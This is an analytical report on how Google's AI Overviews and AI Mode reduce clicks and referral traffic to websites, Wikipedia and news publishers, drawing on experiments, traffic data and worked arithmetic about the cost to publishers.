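Clicks to websites were 39.8% lower when Google showed an AI Overview, and searches that ended without a click were 34.5% more common. The paper's April draft gave almost the same estimates, 38% and 33%. Clicks on advertisements hardly changed, so the summaries reduced visits to websites without measurably hurting Google's own advertising.

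The researchers counted unpaid clicks from anywhere on the results page, including clicks on links inside an Overview, so the 39.8% is the loss that remains after counting the visits Overviews send. Agarwal and Sen report that links inside Overviews accounted for only about 8% of all clicks.

Searches that triggered no Overview served as a check on the method. The extension had no Overview to hide in those searches, so the two groups should have clicked about equally often. In the April draft, they averaged 0.63 and 0.66 clicks per search, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

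The position of the Overview seems to matter a great deal. Nearly all of the effect on clicks came from Overviews at the very top of the page, where more than 87% of them appeared. When an Overview appeared further down, people made 0.68 clicks per search with it and 0.69 without it. But Google chooses the position and may put Overviews lower for searches in which people were going to click anyway, so the experiment can't show that moving every Overview down the page would restore visits to websites.

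The first ordinary result lost the most clicks. It received 0.12 clicks per search with an Overview above it, compared with 0.23 when the extension hid the Overview. If the recipe site ranked first for a question about eggs, 1,000 searches would bring it about 120 visits with an Overview and 230 without one.

Across all searches, including the 59% without an Overview, the loss is smaller. People who saw Google as usual made 0.53 clicks per search. Without Overviews they would have made about 0.10 more (0.25 more on each of the 41% of searches with an Overview), so Overviews cut their total clicks by about 16%. This loss grows as Google shows Overviews on more searches. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites a Similarweb estimate that the share of American searches with an Overview rose from 15% to 43% in the year to July 2026. At 15%, the same loss per Overview would have cut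 total clicks by about 6%.

Liu also cites a second randomised experiment, by Wang and colleagues, which found a similar fall of about 40%, so the result is much less likely to be a fluke of one extension or one set of participants.

The main doubt is whether the result applies to other people and devices. The participants were Americans at desktop computers, and people who search on a phone see far less of the page at once. Participants rated their comfort with AI tools at about 3.6 out of 5. Hiding Overviews added about 0.27 clicks per search among those most comfortable with AI, but 0.15 among the rest. If Prolific's members are more comfortable with AI than other Americans, the national effect may be somewhat smaller. The effect was larger among people over 37 than among younger people, but about the same for men and women.

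The experiment had fewer participants than the roughly 1,500 planned in its registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). The shortfall makes little difference to the main result, which is large, but it leaves more uncertainty about smaller effects.

### Whether people searched more or were better served

Google argues that AI answers lead people to search more, which could make up for fewer clicks per search. In the April draft, people who saw Overviews averaged 98 searches in two weeks, five more than people who didn't. That difference has a margin of error of about 17 searches either way. Searches would have to grow by about 19% to offset a 16% fall in clicks per search, and growth of that size is just within the margin.

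Total clicks are a better test because they include visits from any extra searching. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw it made about 16 clicks in two weeks. People who didn't see it made 7.6 more, with a margin of error of about four. The experiment found no sign that people who saw Overviews made up the difference on other searches, so extra searching did not replace the lost visits over those two weeks. A longer experiment might find otherwise, since people may take months to get used to asking Google more questions.

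The experiment also tested Google's claim that Overviews mainly remove "bounce" clicks. If that were true, the group without Overviews would have pressed the back button more often, or left more pages within ten seconds without doing anything. The researchers found no meaningful difference on either measure or in time spent on a page, so by these measures the lost visits were as good as the ones websites kept.

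When the researchers asked participants to rate Google on a five-point scale, both groups gave it about 4 for overall satisfaction and about the same for the quality of information. The groups also rated information as equally easy to find, so the ratings didn't show a benefit that might justify the lost visits. Because people gave one overall opinion after two weeks, the ratings might not capture a small benefit, such as a few seconds saved on each search. But they make it hard to argue that Overviews are a large improvement that users would miss.

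### The people sent to AI Mode

People in the AI Mode group made 0.36 clicks per search, about a third fewer than the 0.53 made by people using Google as usual. The researchers counted a whole conversation as one search, even if it contained several questions, so clicks per question were probably even lower.

This comparison is much weaker than the one between the first two groups because many people left. Some removed the extension, and others installed another one that forced Google to show plain web results. Those who stayed may have been people who seldom click links anyway, in which case AI Mode caused less of the fall.

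The people who stayed also rated Google lower than the group using ordinary search did, by 1.14 points for overall satisfaction and 0.87 points for ease of finding information. The dropouts probably liked it even less. People who choose AI Mode themselves may be happier with it than people whom an extension sends there for every search, including searches for a website they already know.

Standalone chatbots send people to websites less often than Google does. Liu cites research by Shi and colleagues, who found that a visit to another site accompanied 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. A session can contain several questions, so the gap per question is probably wider. But many people use ChatGPT for tasks such as writing and programming, for which they would never have visited a website, so the two percentages don't show how many visits a website loses when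 somebody switches from Google to ChatGPT.

### Wikipedia in three languages

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan studied how the launch of Google's AI Overviews affected visits to Wikipedia. Google launched the feature in the United States in May 2024 and began introducing it in the European Union in March 2025. English Wikipedia has many American readers, while most readers of the German and French editions live outside the United States. The researchers counted monthly visits from search engines between December 2023 and December 2024 for about 500,000 articles that exist in both English and German, and about 530,000 that exist in both English and French.

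The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose the English article on volcanoes had 1,000 search visits a month before the launch and 900 afterwards, while the German one went from 200 to 190. The German article kept 95% of its visits. If the English article would have done the same without the launch, it would have had 950 visits. Its 900 visits are 5.3% fewer, and that shortfall is the estimated effect of the launch.

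Across all the articles, English search visits fell 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French. The average of these two declines amounts to about 100 million fewer visits to English Wikipedia a month. Wikipedia is among the sources AI summaries cite most often, but these citations evidently didn't bring in enough readers to make up for the loss.

The method works only if English visits would have kept pace with German and French ones without Overviews. The researchers found no steady drift between the languages in the five months before the launch. They also found no significant effect when they repeated the analysis with a false launch date in March instead of May, as expected if the method is sound.

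They also tested whether the result would hold if English and German visits had drifted apart for unrelated reasons. It held for drifts in each month after the launch of up to 40% of the largest monthly change before it. For French, the limit was 35%. Larger drifts could explain the whole fall, so the test is reassuring but doesn't rule out another cause. The French comparison may also understate the loss, because English visits were growing relative to French ones before the launch. If that growth would have continued, the true loss was closer to 10% or 11%.

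The result also depends on the comparison language. Search visits to English articles fell by 16.53% relative to Japanese articles in the three months after the launch. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat this only as support for the direction of the effect, because Japanese Wikipedia has a very different audience and the period was short.

An earlier version of their paper, from February 2026, estimated a fall of about 15%. It compared all page views, not just visits from search engines, and used articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. Other papers still cite that figure, including *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026). The newer estimates of about 5% are better evidence for the effect of AI Overviews because they count the visits that Overviews could directly prevent.

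### How a 5% fall can fit with a 40% fall

The two studies' results are closer than they look. Agarwal and Sen measured the loss on searches that produced an Overview, while the Wikipedia study averaged over readers worldwide, most of whom couldn't see Overviews for much of the period. Scaling up the Wikipedia figure to account for those readers makes the two easier to compare.

Suppose English Wikipedia would have received 1,000 visits from search engines without AI Overviews:

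1. About 40% of its readers are in the United States, which gives 400 visits.
2. About 90% of searches use Google, which leaves 360 visits that Overviews could have affected.
3. A fall of 5.45% is a loss of 54.5 visits. If the whole loss came from those 360, they fell by 54.5 / 360, or about 15%. The French comparison gives about 13%.

That 15% has nothing to do with the 15% in the earlier version of the Wikipedia paper. It is also still an average over American Google searches with and without an Overview. To get the loss per Overview, it has to be divided by the share of those searches that showed one. The study didn't record that share, so the answer depends on an assumption:

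| Share of these searches with an Overview | Implied fall in visits when one appeared |
|---|---|
| 20% | 76% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 40% | 38% |
| 60% | 25% |

The third row is close to the experiment's 39.8%. Overviews were probably on fewer than 40% of all American searches in 2024, since the Pew Research Center found them on only 18% even in March 2025. But people often reach Wikipedia by looking up a fact, and Google shows Overviews more often for those searches. Wikipedia also tends to rank near the top, where the experiment found losses of about half. If Wikipedia's loss was that large, Overviews needed to appear on only about 30% of the searches. The two studies are therefore compatible, although the calculation can't prove that they agree.

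The calculation also treats everyone outside the United States as unaffected, but Google brought Overviews to Britain, India and other countries in August 2024, and to more than 100 countries that October. More than 360 of the 1,000 visits were therefore exposed in the later months, and the true loss among them was probably below 15%. The calculation uses Google's worldwide share of searches, which may differ from its share among Americans reading Wikipedia. It also assumes that Americans make up the same share of visits from search engines as of all Wikipedia readers.

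The same arithmetic suggests that the estimate from the Japanese comparison is too high. A fall of 16.53% would mean that American visits from Google fell by about 46% across all searches, with or without an Overview. That would be a bigger loss than the experiment found, even if every search had shown an Overview. Something other than AI Overviews, perhaps a difference in the school year, probably widened the gap between English and Japanese.

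### Studies that only observe

Most of the widely quoted figures come from studies that observed people or websites without changing what anyone saw. One of the more careful is *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, by Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center. It used software to record the browsing of 900 American adults, with their consent, in March 2025. The participants opened 91,121 Google results pages. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview on only 1% of visits. They stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

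This comparison may mislead because Google shows Overviews for particular kinds of search. If it favours simple questions, and people seldom click after asking those, clicks would be lower on pages with Overviews even if nobody read the Overviews. The gap remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length of each search, whether it began with a question word, whether it had both a noun and a verb, and each person's usual behaviour. They still say they can't establish cause and effect from their data, because searches can differ in ways that these adjustments miss.

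The researchers recorded people's searches in March but collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April. Google may have added or removed some Overviews in between, so a few searches are probably in the wrong category. If these mistakes were random, they would make the gap look smaller than it was.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment lets us check how misleading Pew's kind of comparison is. In the April draft, among people who saw Google as usual, searches with an Overview led to 0.38 clicks on average, and searches without one led to 0.63. An observer comparing the two would have found a gap of about 40%. The true effect in the same draft, measured by hiding the Overviews, was 38%. So in that sample, the kinds of search that trigger Overviews would have led to nearly as many clicks as other searches if Google had left the Overviews out. Pew's participants may have been different, but the Overviews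 probably caused most of its gap of nearly half.

PPC Land reports that Ahrefs put the top-ranking page's loss of clicks at 34.5% in April 2025, based on an analysis of 300,000 keywords, and at 58% in February 2026. The later estimate is higher than the experiment's 40%, but it covers only the top result, which has the most clicks to lose. In the experiment, the first result lost 48% of its clicks when an Overview appeared above it, which is fairly close to Ahrefs's 58%.

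The rise from 34.5% to 58% doesn't necessarily mean that each Overview now reduces clicks more. Google was adding Overviews to more searches, and the top result in those searches may have had more clicks to lose. Other changes to Google's results could also have reduced clicks on the top result.

Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, reported an even larger fall. It examined searches with AI Overviews for 42 client organisations and found that click-through rates on unpaid results fell by 61% between June 2024 and September 2025. Rates for paid advertisements on the same searches fell by 68%. Part of the decline Seer found probably came from other changes over those 15 months, such as a different mix of searches or a more crowded page. If Overviews had cut clicks on advertisements by 68%, people in the experiment who didn't see Overviews should have clicked about three times as many advertisements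 as people who did, but the two groups clicked about the same number.

### Which websites lose less

Overviews harm a website most when they answer the question that would have led someone to it. In the June version of the experiment, 71% of searches were informational, meaning the person wanted to learn something. When one of these searches would have shown an Overview, hiding it added 0.26 clicks on average. The researchers found no clear effect on searches for a particular website or on searches by people who wanted to buy or do something, but there were fewer of these, so the experiment could have missed a modest loss. A shop or newspaper that people look for by name is probably safer than a site they find by asking a question, such as how long to boil an egg.

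A website also keeps its clicks when Google shows no Overview. In March and April 2026, Xu and colleagues measured how often Overviews appear by running 55,393 popular searches from Google Trends, a public service that shows which searches are rising. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of them, about a third of the rate Agarwal and Sen found among ordinary users. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions but only 9.5% for the others, and it was lower for political subjects. Trending searches are often the name of a team or a person in the news, so Overviews may appear less often on searches that lead to breaking news sites than on those that lead to recipe or health sites.

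A few sites may gain readers because Overviews cite them when the first page of results for the same search does not. This was true of nearly 30% of the websites cited in the Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected. A small site in that position has few clicks to lose, but most such sites will probably gain little because people click so few of these links. The links also go disproportionately to famous sites. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together received 15% of the links in Pew's data, while all news organisations received 5%, according to Fortune (2025).

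Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, is the clearest case of a site that may have gained from AI summaries. Google lists Reddit's adult communities in its ordinary results but keeps them out of AI Overviews, while other communities can appear in both. In *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) followed 105,012 communities from January 2024 to July 2025 and compared the two kinds before and after Google expanded Overviews to six more countries in August 2024. Comments in the communities that Overviews could cite rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%.

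The gains were two to three times as large in communities built around opinions and personal experience as in mainly factual ones. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a summary can fully answer a question about the capital of France, but someone who asks what it is like to live in Paris still has to open the discussion. Small and mid-sized communities gained the most in relative terms, which suggests that Overviews led people to discussions they wouldn't otherwise have found.

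The study counted comments, not visits, so it doesn't show that Reddit received more traffic from Google. Most people who read a discussion never write in it, and existing members could have commented more for other reasons. The 12% is also relative to the adult communities, so it could partly reflect a decline there. Americans had already had Overviews for three months by August 2024, which makes the before-and-after comparison less clear. For a publisher, the study is better evidence about which kinds of writing can keep an audience when a summary is available than about how much traffic to expect.

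The advantage of first-hand writing seems to weaken when people can ask the AI follow-up questions. After AI Mode arrived, the extra gain in comments in Reddit's experience-based communities disappeared, and the extra gain in the number of people commenting shrank by 59%. Those figures cover only about two months of AI Mode, when few people were used to it, but Google has since combined it with AI Overviews.

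## How far search traffic has fallen, and how much of the fall is due to AI

Google sent publishers about 40% fewer visits in July 2026 than a year earlier, according to Chartbeat, which measures traffic on thousands of websites. AI Overviews became much more common over those twelve months, which alone would have cut clicks from Google to an average website by about 11%. AI Mode, chatbots, and changes in Google's rankings and readers' habits probably account for the rest, but nobody has measured how much each contributed.

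### What publishers have recorded

According to Chartbeat's yearly playbook for publishers, visits from Google to hundreds of publishers fell 40% in a year, twice as steep a fall as the year before (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*). If visits fell by about 20% and then by 40%, these publishers were left with about 48 visits from Google for every 100 they had in July 2024.

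Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, IGN and PCMag, has lost almost exactly as much. Its chief executive, Vivek Shah, told analysts in November 2026 that unpaid Google referrals fell about 37% in the third quarter, after a fall of about 23% a year earlier, according to *Ziff Davis loses 37% of Google traffic* (Rijo, 2026). Together the two falls come to 51%. Shah added that the company's content had appeared in Google's AI features about 2.7 billion times, nearly ten times its number of clicks from Google Search. That ratio is less alarming given that people ignore most ordinary links too. With a click-through rate of 8%, the recipe site's link appears more than 12 times for every click.

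Small sites have lost the largest share of their search traffic. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) reports that page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025 across more than 4,000 sites. Traffic from all search engines fell 22% at sites with more than 100,000 page views a day, 47% at medium-sized sites, and 60% at sites with 1,000 to 10,000. Chartbeat labels these three figures as changes over one year, but Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), which uses Chartbeat's data, describes them as falls over two years. A 60% fall over two years is about 37% a year. Large publishers may have lost less because more people search for them by name, and AI Overviews seem to affect those searches less.

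Losses were smaller in 2025. Digital Content Next, a trade body whose members include The New York Times and Condé Nast, collected figures from 19 of its roughly 40 member companies. Over eight weeks in May and June, their median fall in Google referrals was 10% from a year earlier, with 7% for the 12 news companies and 14% for the other seven. The 25% in the headline of Digiday's *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic* is the top of the range, since most members' sites had lost between 1% and 25%. Jason Kint, who runs the trade body, blamed AI Overviews, but traffic figures alone can't establish the cause.

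Some much larger percentages measure click-through rates instead of traffic. DMG Media's 89% is the largest fall in click-through rate it reported, not a fall in total visits to the Daily Mail. A British magazine trade body told the competition regulator about a similar case, in which one publisher's page about getting rid of an insect stayed on the first page of Google's results and appeared there about as often as before, but its click-through rate fell 88%, from 5.1% to 0.6%. If that page had supplied 2% of the publisher's search visits, the publisher would have lost less than 2% of those visits.

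By contrast, the French newspaper Le Monde says its audience hasn't dropped since AI Overviews launched in France (Southern, 2026, *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven't Hurt Its Audience So Far*). But its visits from Google may still have fallen, because its growing number of subscribers and app readers could have kept the total steady.

| Whose figures | Sites and period | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
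| Chartbeat, via Abu-Fadel | Hundreds of publishers, July 2025 to July 2026 | Referrals from Google Search | Down 40% |
| Chartbeat | More than 4,000 sites, December 2024 to December 2025 | Page views from Google Search | Down 34% |
| Chartbeat | Large, medium and small sites, over one or two years | Page views from all search | Down 22%, 47% and 60% |
| Ziff Davis, via Rijo | Its own sites, third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | Unpaid referrals from Google | Down about 37% |
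| Digital Content Next, via Digiday | 19 companies, May and June 2025 against a year earlier | Referrals from Google Search (median) | Down 10% |
| DMG Media | The worst case it reported | Click-through rate | Down 89% |
| Le Monde, via Southern | One newspaper, since AI Overviews launched in France | Total audience | No drop |

Total readership has generally fallen less than visits from search. Chartbeat's *Pageviews are down, but AI’s impact is complicated* reports that weekly page views across its network fell about 6% between 2024 and 2025, from 7.64 billion to 7.19 billion, and calls this a normal fluctuation after a year of big elections. Some companies have done worse. Rijo (2026) reported in November, in *People Inc. loses 26% of core web sessions*, that People Inc.'s main websites had 26% fewer sessions. USA TODAY Co.'s monthly audience fell 14% in a year, to 161 million people.

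### The starting month changes the answer

Chartbeat also supplied figures for a Reuters Institute report on the news industry. They show that Google search referrals to more than 2,500 sites fell by a third in the year to November 2025, but were down only 21% from May 2023 (Tobitt, 2026, *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*).

The two figures together imply that traffic rose before it fell. If the May 2023 level is set at 100, traffic was at 79 in November 2025. That was two-thirds of the level a year earlier, so November 2024 must have been about 118. Google was therefore sending these sites more visits six months after AI Overviews launched in the United States than it had a year before the launch.

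Measuring from November 2024 can exaggerate the fall in visits to news sites, because the American presidential election raised their traffic that month. This also affects *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026), which shows visits to top American news sites falling 30%, from a peak of about 68 million that month to 47.6 million in August 2026. But the election can't explain the whole fall, because Chartbeat found almost the same fall in Google visits, 34%, when it started from December.

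A more useful clue is when the losses sped up. Rijo (2026), in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*, gives search's share of page views for seven quarters, starting with the first quarter of 2025:

| 2025 Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | 2026 Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 13% | 13% | 12% |

Search kept its share of North American page views for more than a year after AI Overviews launched, then lost nearly half of it within twelve months. If total page views in North America held steady, as Chartbeat says they did across its whole network, page views from search fell by about 43%, close to the 40% in its other data. Search's share fell in nine of the ten regions Chartbeat tracks and rose only in Africa. Search still supplies about one page view in eight in North America, so VandeHei exaggerated when he said that Google had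 all but stopped sending readers.

The steady share before autumn 2025 may hide an earlier loss. Chartbeat counts Google Discover, a feed of articles that Google shows phone users without a search, as part of search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* reports that search including Discover supplied 19% of traffic to 565 American and British news sites in July 2025, up from 15.5% in January 2019. But Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search* indicates that Discover was making up for lost traffic from traditional search. Readers who open an article from the feed haven't searched for anything, so the rise in the combined share is weak evidence that people still click on search results.

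The timing of the fall in search traffic fits the spread of AI answers better than their launch. The share of American searches with an AI Overview nearly tripled in the year to July 2026, and AI Mode reached most of the world in October 2025. Publishers had expected a slower fall. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* describes a survey of 280 media leaders, who predicted on average that search referrals would fall 43% over three years.

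Comparing search with Discover also gives a rough test of whether people simply became less interested in the news. Weaker interest should reduce visits from both, whereas Overviews appear only in search. In the year to December 2025, Chartbeat's sites lost 34% of their page views from Google Search and 16% of those from Discover. They kept 66% of their search views and 84% of their Discover views, so search fell 21% relative to Discover. In the Reuters Institute's sample, the falls were 33% and 21%, so search fell 15% relative to Discover.

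This comparison is only a crude difference-in-differences, because Discover is a poor control group. Google chooses what the feed contains, and it had begun adding AI summaries to it by July 2025, according to CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025). If those summaries also reduced visits, the comparison understates the effect of AI.

### What AI Overviews could explain

The share of searches with an Overview and the loss of clicks on each one give an estimate of the total loss. The calculation below uses 42% for the share and 38% for the loss, which Agarwal and Sen measured by hiding Overviews from some people. It also assumes that searches with and without an Overview would otherwise lead to equally many clicks, here 0.6 each:

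1. Without Overviews, 1,000 searches would bring websites 600 clicks.
2. Overviews appear on 420 of those searches, which would otherwise have brought 252 clicks.
3. Losing 38% of the 252 clicks costs websites about 96.
4. Those 96 clicks are 16% of the original 600.

With equal clicks, the answer is just 0.42 × 0.38. If they differ, suppose a search that triggers an Overview would otherwise lead to *k* times as many clicks as one that doesn't. The total then falls by 0.38 × 0.42*k* / (0.42*k* + 0.58):

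| Clicks that searches with an Overview would otherwise bring | Fall in total clicks |
|---|---|
| Half as many as other searches (*k* = 0.5) | 10% |
| As many as other searches (*k* = 1) | 16% |
| Twice as many as other searches (*k* = 2) | 22% |

The middle row is the most realistic for all websites together, because the two kinds of search were nearly equal in the experiment. An individual publisher could be in either of the other rows.

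The 16% and Chartbeat's 40% have different baselines, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much of the fall has other causes. The 16% compares Google with Overviews to Google without any. Chartbeat compared July 2026 with July 2025, when many searches already had an Overview, so only the Overviews that Google added in between can have contributed to the fall. Similarweb estimates that 15% of searches had an Overview in July 2025 and 43% in July 2026. At those shares, websites get 94.3% and then 83.7% of the clicks they would get without Overviews, which is a fall of 11%.

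Percentage falls also multiply rather than add. If AI Overviews alone would have reduced 100 visits to 89, and publishers got 60, then other causes reduced the 89 to 60, a further fall of about a third.

Finally, the samples differ. Agarwal and Sen studied Americans on desktop computers and counted their clicks to all kinds of websites. Chartbeat's figures cover publishers and include readers on phones and in other countries. Publishers that mainly answer questions have probably lost more than the average website. If the share of a site's searches that show an Overview rose from 20% to 80% in a year, its clicks would fall by about 25%. The largest possible fall, if the share rose from 0% to 100%, would be 38%.

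Even that is slightly less than the 40% that Chartbeat's publishers lost on average, so Overviews are unlikely to be the only cause unless each one takes a larger share of publishers' clicks than it did in the experiment. That is possible for some publishers, since the top result lost about half its clicks. Overviews could explain nearly all of the loss at a recipe site that ranks first for common questions, but very little of it at a newspaper that people look up by name.

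AI Mode, which was only two months old in July 2025, probably explains some of the rest. People assigned to AI Mode in the experiment clicked about a third less. If a quarter of searches had moved to AI Mode by July 2026, which is a guess, clicks would have fallen by a further 8%.

### Declines that began before AI Overviews

People were clicking less often long before May 2024. SparkToro estimates that 49% of Google searches ended without a click in 2019, 60% in 2024 and 68% in early 2026, according to The Blog Herald's *Zero-click Google searches passed two-thirds in early 2026* (2026).

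If those estimates are comparable, the share of searches that led to a click fell by about 5% a year from 2019 to 2024, and by about 10% a year after that. The older trend could therefore account for perhaps half of the recent fall, but only if it would have continued at the same rate without AI.

Newspapers' records give less support to the idea of a long decline in search traffic. In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2026) tested for sudden shifts in visits to 30 newspaper sites, adjusting for the season and the day of the week, and detected a modest drop in early 2023. The decline before May 2024 was in direct visits, which people make by typing an address or using a bookmark. Visits from search stayed roughly level until AI Overviews arrived, and then both kinds fell. Search visits may have held steady in the earlier years because people searched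 more, even as they clicked less often per search.

Visits to the web as a whole have also been falling since before Overviews existed. SparkToro estimates that visits to the million most popular sites peaked in early 2022 and had fallen 12.2% by the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users*). Part of this fall may be a return to normal after the pandemic, when people spent more time online. The estimate covers visits from every source, so it suggests that the web faces other problems but is weaker evidence about what caused a 40% fall in Google referrals.

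### Changes to Google's rankings

In August 2024, Google released a core update, its name for the broadest changes to how it orders results, and also brought Overviews to more countries. Zhao and Berman point out that either could have reduced newspapers' search traffic that summer, and their data can't separate the two effects.

A ranking update mostly moves clicks from one website to another, which doesn't explain why fewer searches end in a click. It can still ruin a small travel site whose pages drop from the first page of results to the third, and it can hurt publishers as a group if Google favours forums over articles.

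Pages that keep their ranking help separate the effect of AI from the effect of ranking lower. The British magazine trade body reported that many of its members' click-through rates had fallen 10% to 25% in a year even where their rankings were stable. Digiday reports that one car publisher lost 25% of the traffic to its pages that ranked first, although its visibility in search had risen by 7%. A lower ranking can't explain these losses. The most likely cause is an AI Overview above the first result, although more advertisements or videos there could have a similar effect. The trade body chose these examples to persuade a regulator, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

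Ranking changes may matter more for small sites, whose 60% loss is hard to explain by AI Overviews alone. Chartbeat's figures don't show how many of those sites fell in the rankings.

### Lost habits, apps and video

Changes in readers' habits may explain some of the decline. Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that AI is not the root cause of publishers' problems, because visits from people who go straight to a publisher's site or search for it by name had been collapsing for some time. Search Engine Land's figures support this, showing that direct visits fell from a pandemic high of 16.3% of traffic to 11.5%.

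A newspaper can also lose search traffic without AI answers replacing any visits. Many people reach a newspaper by typing its name into Google, and analytics software counts them as visitors from search. If they lose interest in the newspaper, that traffic falls.

Chartbeat's newer data suggest the opposite. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that direct traffic grew as search traffic fell. Internal traffic (clicks from one page of a site to another) also grew, as did "dark social", Chartbeat's term for visits from emails, apps and messages that carry no record of their source.

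Part of this disagreement may come from measuring shares instead of visits. When search traffic falls, the shares of other sources rise even if their visits don't. Internal traffic rose from about 38% of page views on news sites in 2024 to about 41% by the end of 2025. If those shares are applied to the totals for Chartbeat's whole network, internal page views rose from 2.90 billion a week to 2.95 billion, or less than 2%. Existing readers may be slightly more loyal, but their extra page views have not made up for the lost search traffic.

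Search traffic may also have fallen because people get news or recipes from apps and videos instead of searching for them. The available traffic data can't test this well. SparkToro's estimate leaves out app use, so time that moves from websites to TikTok looks the same as time people no longer spend online. Within the browser, the 100 largest sites' share of visits has grown surprisingly little, from 33.3% at the end of 2021 to 36.2% in the third quarter of 2026.

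Referrals to publishers from Facebook have halved since 2019 and those from X have fallen by three-quarters, according to Search Engine Land. These losses help explain publishers' weak total traffic, but they are separate from the fall in visits from Google. Google says that people are searching more. If so, the move to apps and video can't be the main reason for a 40% fall, although people may well search less for the kinds of thing publishers write about.

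### Questions that go to chatbots instead

A person who asks ChatGPT how long to boil an egg may not search Google at all. A recipe site then loses a possible visit, but its click-through rate doesn't change because its link never appeared in Google's results.

*The big winners and losers in U.S. website traffic* (Jarboe, 2026) reported in September that ChatGPT's American traffic had risen 48% in a year while Bing's had fallen 50%. Bing's users may have gone to ChatGPT, Google or an app. Chartbeat's 40% figure covers only Google, so it doesn't include Bing's losses.

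ChatGPT's website gained 60 billion visits worldwide in a year, more than any other site, according to estimates by the data company Sensor Tower published in Digital Today. Google Search and YouTube together received more than 1.6 trillion visits, so ChatGPT's gain was less than 4% of their total. Many of the visits to ChatGPT had nothing to do with searching. Chatbots have probably taken some searches from Google, but as of 2026 too few to explain most of the traffic publishers have lost.

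AI's effect on search traffic is larger than the effect of Overviews alone when we count the questions people take to ChatGPT instead of Google. The experiment that hid Overviews can't measure this loss, because those searches are missing from both groups.

### The visits that chatbots send back

Chatbots replace very few of the visits that publishers have lost from search. Referrals from ChatGPT more than tripled between December 2024 and December 2025, but all chatbots combined still supplied less than 1% of page views in Chartbeat's network. PPC Land cites Chartbeat figures, reported in January 2026, that put ChatGPT's share of publishers' traffic at 0.02% and Perplexity's at 0.002%. Similarweb's estimate for American news and media sites is higher, at 0.27%, but it covers all generative AI.

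In North America, search's share of page views fell by nine percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Chatbots account for less than 1% of page views, so they can't have replaced more than a ninth of that loss. If ChatGPT's share is 0.02%, it replaced about one in 450 of the lost page views, and even if that share tripled every year, it would take more than five years to reach 9%.

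TollBit estimated in February 2025 that AI search services sent sites 95.7% less click-through traffic than ordinary Google searches did, according to CJR. The estimate is nearly two years old, and TollBit earns money when publishers charge AI companies instead of relying on visits.

Chatbots send more readers to some kinds of sites than to others. Chartbeat found that between January 2024 and early February 2026, they brought news sites an average of 4.8 page views per article, compared with 8.6 for health sites and 10.6 for home and garden sites. People who ask a chatbot about a sick plant seem more likely to want the full instructions than people who ask about the day's news. But even ten page views in two years is very few for an article.

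Visits through links in AI Overviews and AI Mode come from Google, so Chartbeat's Google figures should already include most of them, and the 40% fall is the decline after counting them.

Chartbeat could also be missing some visits from chatbots. A link opened inside a phone app often carries no record of where it came from, so analytics software may count the visit as "dark social". Dark social grew from about 7% of traffic in 2024 to 10% in January 2026, although emails and private messages may account for most of that. Even if chatbots had caused the whole three-point increase, they would have replaced only about a third of the nine percentage points that search lost in North America.

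## What lost visits cost publishers

How much a publisher loses when search traffic falls depends on what share of its visits come from search and how much of its income depends on visits. The same fall can put one publisher out of business and cost another about 2% of its income. At large companies, advertising income has so far fallen much less than traffic, partly because their advertising prices have risen. Some small sites that rely on advertising have lost 65% or more of that income, though AI answers probably don't explain the whole loss.

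### From visits to income

Suppose a gardening site gets one million visits a month. Readers open two pages per visit, and advertisers pay the site $15 for every thousand pages viewed. Its two million page views bring in $30,000, or three cents a visit. If half of the visits come from search and 40% of those disappear, the site loses 200,000 visits and $6,000 a month, which is 20% of its income.

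To get that percentage directly, multiply the share of visits that come from search by the share of those visits lost, and then by the share of income that depends on visits. For the gardening site, this is 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. Each site below has the same million visits and $30,000 of advertising, and loses 40% of its search visits:

| Site | Visits from search | Subscription income | Income lost | Fall in total income |
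|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site that answers common questions | 80% | None | $9,600 | 32% |
| Gardening site | 50% | None | $6,000 | 20% |
| Gardening site with subscribers | 50% | $70,000 | $6,000 | 6% |
| Newspaper whose readers mostly come directly | 20% | $70,000 | $2,400 | 2.4% |

Most of a site's costs stay the same when its traffic falls. If each of these sites made a profit of $5,000 a month before the fall, the first would now lose $4,600 a month and the gardening site would lose $1,000. The newspaper would still make $2,600.

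In the table, a search visit earns as much as any other visit, which probably overstates its value. Rijo reports that Mike Reed, who runs USA TODAY Co., called search visitors the lowest-value users by CPM, the price of a thousand ad views. If a search visit to the gardening site earned half as much as any other visit, the same loss of traffic would cost it $4,000, or 13% of its income.

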